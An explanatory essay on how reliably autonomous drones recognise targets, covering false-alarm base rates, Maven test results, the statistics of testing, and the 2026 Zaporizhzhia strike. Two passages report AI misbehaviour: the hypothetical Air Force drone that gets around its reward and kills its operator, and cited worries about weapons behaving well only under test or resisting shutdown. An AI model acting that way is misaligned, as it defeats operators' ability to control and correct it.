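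Suppose a drone force examines 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are enemy launchers. The software detects 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of other vehicles. On average, it flags 9.5 launchers and 19.8 of the other 990 vehicles. If the drones attack everything the software flags, about two-thirds of the attacks will be on vehicles that are not launchers.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula for software that flags people as suspects, and the same arithmetic applies to software that flags vehicles as targets. If π is the share of vehicles that are targets, s the share of targets the software finds and q its false alarm rate, the share of flagged vehicles that are targets is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

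| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | False alarm rate | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |

If the false alarm rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, about nine in ten attacks will be correct. But if the first attacks destroy nine of the ten launchers and the drones keep searching similar traffic, half of the later attacks will be wrong, even though the software has not changed. In an armored column where half the vehicles are targets, even the software with the 2 percent rate identifies targets correctly nearly every time.

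If a human crew had a 2 percent false alarm rate, about two-thirds of the trucks it identified as targets on this road would also be civilian. But a crew might look at 50 civilian trucks in a day and misjudge one, while the drones look at 990 and misjudge 20. Commanders want automation partly because it can search more ground, so it could cause more wrong strikes than crews do, even at the same error rate.

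A person in the loop who caught 60 percent of the false alarms and never rejected a real launcher would cut the wrong attacks from 19.8 to about eight, but those would still be nearly half of all attacks.

Programmers can also raise the confidence threshold and accept more missed targets. If that lowers the detection rate to 70 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, the drones would hit seven launchers and one other vehicle. This is a good trade for civilians, but it depends on the confidence scores remaining reliable outside test conditions.

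Another option is to require two sensors to agree. If a camera and a radar each had a 2 percent false alarm rate and made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about only 0.04 percent of civilian vehicles. Looking twice with the same camera helps much less, since a pipe truck that resembles a launcher in one picture will probably resemble one in the next.

### What US tests have found

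The best-known US figures, from 2024, come from tests of Maven that Bloomberg reported. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Those numbers cannot be used in the formula because they do not include a false alarm rate. Suppose two programs each find 60 percent of the ten launchers, but one has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and the other a rate of 2 percent. With the first program, 86 percent of attacks would be aimed at launchers, compared with only 23 percent with the second. A program that finds fewer targets than people do could therefore still be safer for civilians if it raised fewer false alarms.

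Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. During one live raid, however, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Software that flags a great deal could produce both results. Such software can be useful when analysts check every flag, but it would be dangerous if each flag led to an attack.

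Computer vision has changed since then, but little newer evidence is public. Manson said the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect imagery of Chinese vessels. The military recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. But she also learned of many problems, and said accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be." On a boat with a single camera, even a little ocean spray could disrupt tracking. The Pentagon does not appear to have published current detection and false alarm rates for these programs.

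Comparing software with people is harder still. Manson said the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 percent figure later provided one, but only for analysts in one set of tests. It does not measure the accuracy of a drone crew who have watched a truck for three hours and know where it came from.

Some supporters are confident anyway. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot." Another wrote that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software might well have noticed the child whom the strike cell overlooked, but it would not have corrected the original mistake about the car, because the label "white Corolla" would have been accurate.

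Researchers could test such claims by running the software on video from past strikes, including ones that went well, without labeling which were which. The results would show how many mistakes the software avoided and how many new ones it made, but not what it would have done if it had been controlling the camera.

### What testing can prove

Suppose testers show the software 300 civilian trucks and it never mistakes one for a launcher. If its true false alarm rate were 1 percent, the chance of no errors in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. To rule out a rate of 0.1 percent or more with the same confidence, they need about 3,000 trials without an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is also about 5 percent. If the software makes one mistake, they need about 4,740 trials in total.

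On the road with ten launchers, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would mean that the drones attack about ten civilian vehicles along with 9.5 launchers. A system could therefore score perfectly on 300 trucks and still be wrong in about half its attacks.

Running 3,000 trials is manageable with still pictures but more expensive with the whole weapon, because the flights have to include the camera's vibration, the approach and the final dive. The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from videos of ten trucks are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten error-free trials can rule out only error rates above 26 percent.

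The same issue affects claims about training. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises software trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. Running time is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't show how varied the frames are. 800,000 separate photographs of tanks in many kinds of weather would be a much richer collection than consecutive frames from a few films, which would show the same tanks repeatedly.

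A larger problem is that any bound covers only the conditions tested. Colijn and Podar describe the usual practice of splitting one collection of data at random, training the software on one part and testing it on the other. If the collection contains no snow, the software is never tested on snow. Two frames taken a second apart can also end up in different parts, so that the software is tested on a scene nearly identical to one it was trained on.

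Suppose the software passes 3,000 trials in summer, but in snow it mistakes one civilian truck in ten for a launcher. If 5 percent of the trucks it scans are in snow, those trucks alone push its overall false alarm rate to 0.5 percent, five times the 0.1 percent bound that the summer test seemed to establish. Testers who wanted the same assurance for each of ten combinations of season and terrain would need 30,000 trials.

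Artificial images can fill some gaps in the data, and developers of military software increasingly use them because real images of enemy missiles from many angles are hard to get. But an error rate measured on artificial images of trucks applies only to those images until someone shows that real trucks give similar results.

Retraining helped Maven recover in Ukraine, but earlier test results no longer fully apply to software that has been retrained. Software that has learned to recognize tanks in snow, for example, may make new mistakes in summer. An army that updates its drones' software every few weeks to keep up with the enemy may never finish 3,000 trials on the version it is using.

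Even a very good test result would not rule out a rare fault shared by every copy of the software. An enemy might find such a fault and trigger it.

Colijn and Podar conclude that autonomous weapons cannot be reliably controlled, because testers cannot measure a danger they have not thought of. Their point about changing conditions is strong, but several of their other worries, such as software that behaves well only during tests or resists being shut down, concern systems that can form plans. They support these worries mostly with invented scenarios, including one in which a weapon told to reduce the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. A small program that only labels vehicles has much less scope for such behavior.

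### The Air Force drone that did not kill its operator

On June 2, 2023, US Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had not run a simulation in which a drone killed its own operator. She called the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment," according to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Losey and Demarest, 2023). A colonel had reportedly described a drone that got around its training and killed its operator, and many people thought the viral story was about a real simulation.

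No drone, real or simulated, had attacked anyone, so the story provides no evidence about how often autonomous drones fail. It does illustrate a design problem that engineers should check for. If a system is rewarded only for destroying targets, nothing in that reward makes it obey an operator who forbids a strike. This problem is separate from target recognition, since the imaginary drone could have identified every target correctly.

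### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone attack of July 6, 2026, is also weak evidence about recognition, even though it comes from actual use. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that people chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and the software was to choose what to hit there, most likely a propane tank. The drone instead struck a nearby building, and the blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

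The evidence that nobody was steering the drone comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and drone experts. The drone was one of about six Molniyas flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, but found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted computer in the drone that struck the city held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects to attack.

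The code is the most important part of the evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route. The terrain pictures could also be used to follow such a route. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but this does not show what they were doing. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

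Even if the findings are right, they do not show that the software misidentified anything. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. It may have correctly recognized a propane tank but hit a wall in the way, which would be a navigation failure. It could also have mistaken something on the building for a tank, which would be a recognition error, or lost control for an unrelated reason. The first explanation best fits the public accounts. Determining what happened would require a record of what the software had labeled and where the drone was steering in its last seconds.

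Russia had been testing such drones around the city since May and launched them in waves. Outsiders also cannot calculate an error rate from the attack, because they do not know how many drones flew, how many selected a target or how many selected the wrong one.

The choice of target is more troubling than the software's possible mistakes. Air defense officials in Zaporizhzhia said Russia's tests had targeted civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment offices, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*. The operators apparently meant to hit a petrol station in a city, so the strike on the building was an unintended engagement. But more reliable recognition would not have made the plan safe, because a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up a propane tank at the station and might have killed more people.

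Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets, against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, said the tests had caused no civilian casualties. This is encouraging if true, but Ukraine would find it hard to check what every drone had hit because it does not control the ground there.

### Radars, ships and armored vehicles

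Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that many targets are much easier to recognize than a launcher in traffic. Besides anti-radar weapons like the Harpy, Wood and colleagues list Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile and the US LRASM, which can select a specific ship from a group. A radar can be recognized by its signals, and few civilian objects are shaped like a destroyer or a tank.

Base rates support this reply, because most of what a missile encounters when fired at a naval formation far from shipping lanes is a target, so even mediocre software will usually be right. Most of its mistakes will also do less harm if no civilians are around. A false alarm that could kill a family on a public road would only waste the drone if it hit a boulder. Testing is easier as well, because an empty stretch of desert or sea has fewer kinds of objects that the software could mistake for targets.

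Matviyuk agrees that automatic targeting works for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged." His company still leaves the final strike to an operator, to protect civilians. So does every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Air Force Times.

A type of target that is easy to identify in one setting can be hard to identify in another. Maven failed to recognize tanks in Ukraine, and a busy strait contains fishing boats, tankers and neutral warships. The defenders' argument therefore depends as much on people judging the area correctly as on the software identifying the object correctly.

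In a Ukrainian test about two years ago, a drone maker sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist. When everything in an area counts as a target, the software hardly needs to recognize anything, but the drone will also attack a surrendering soldier or a villager who never left. Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

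A missile's good results against warships on the open sea do not show that a cheap drone can reliably tell launchers from civilian trucks. To be right about nine out of ten vehicles it identifies as launchers on the road with ten launchers, the drone would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, measured in similar traffic, weather and terrain. No military appears to have published such a result.
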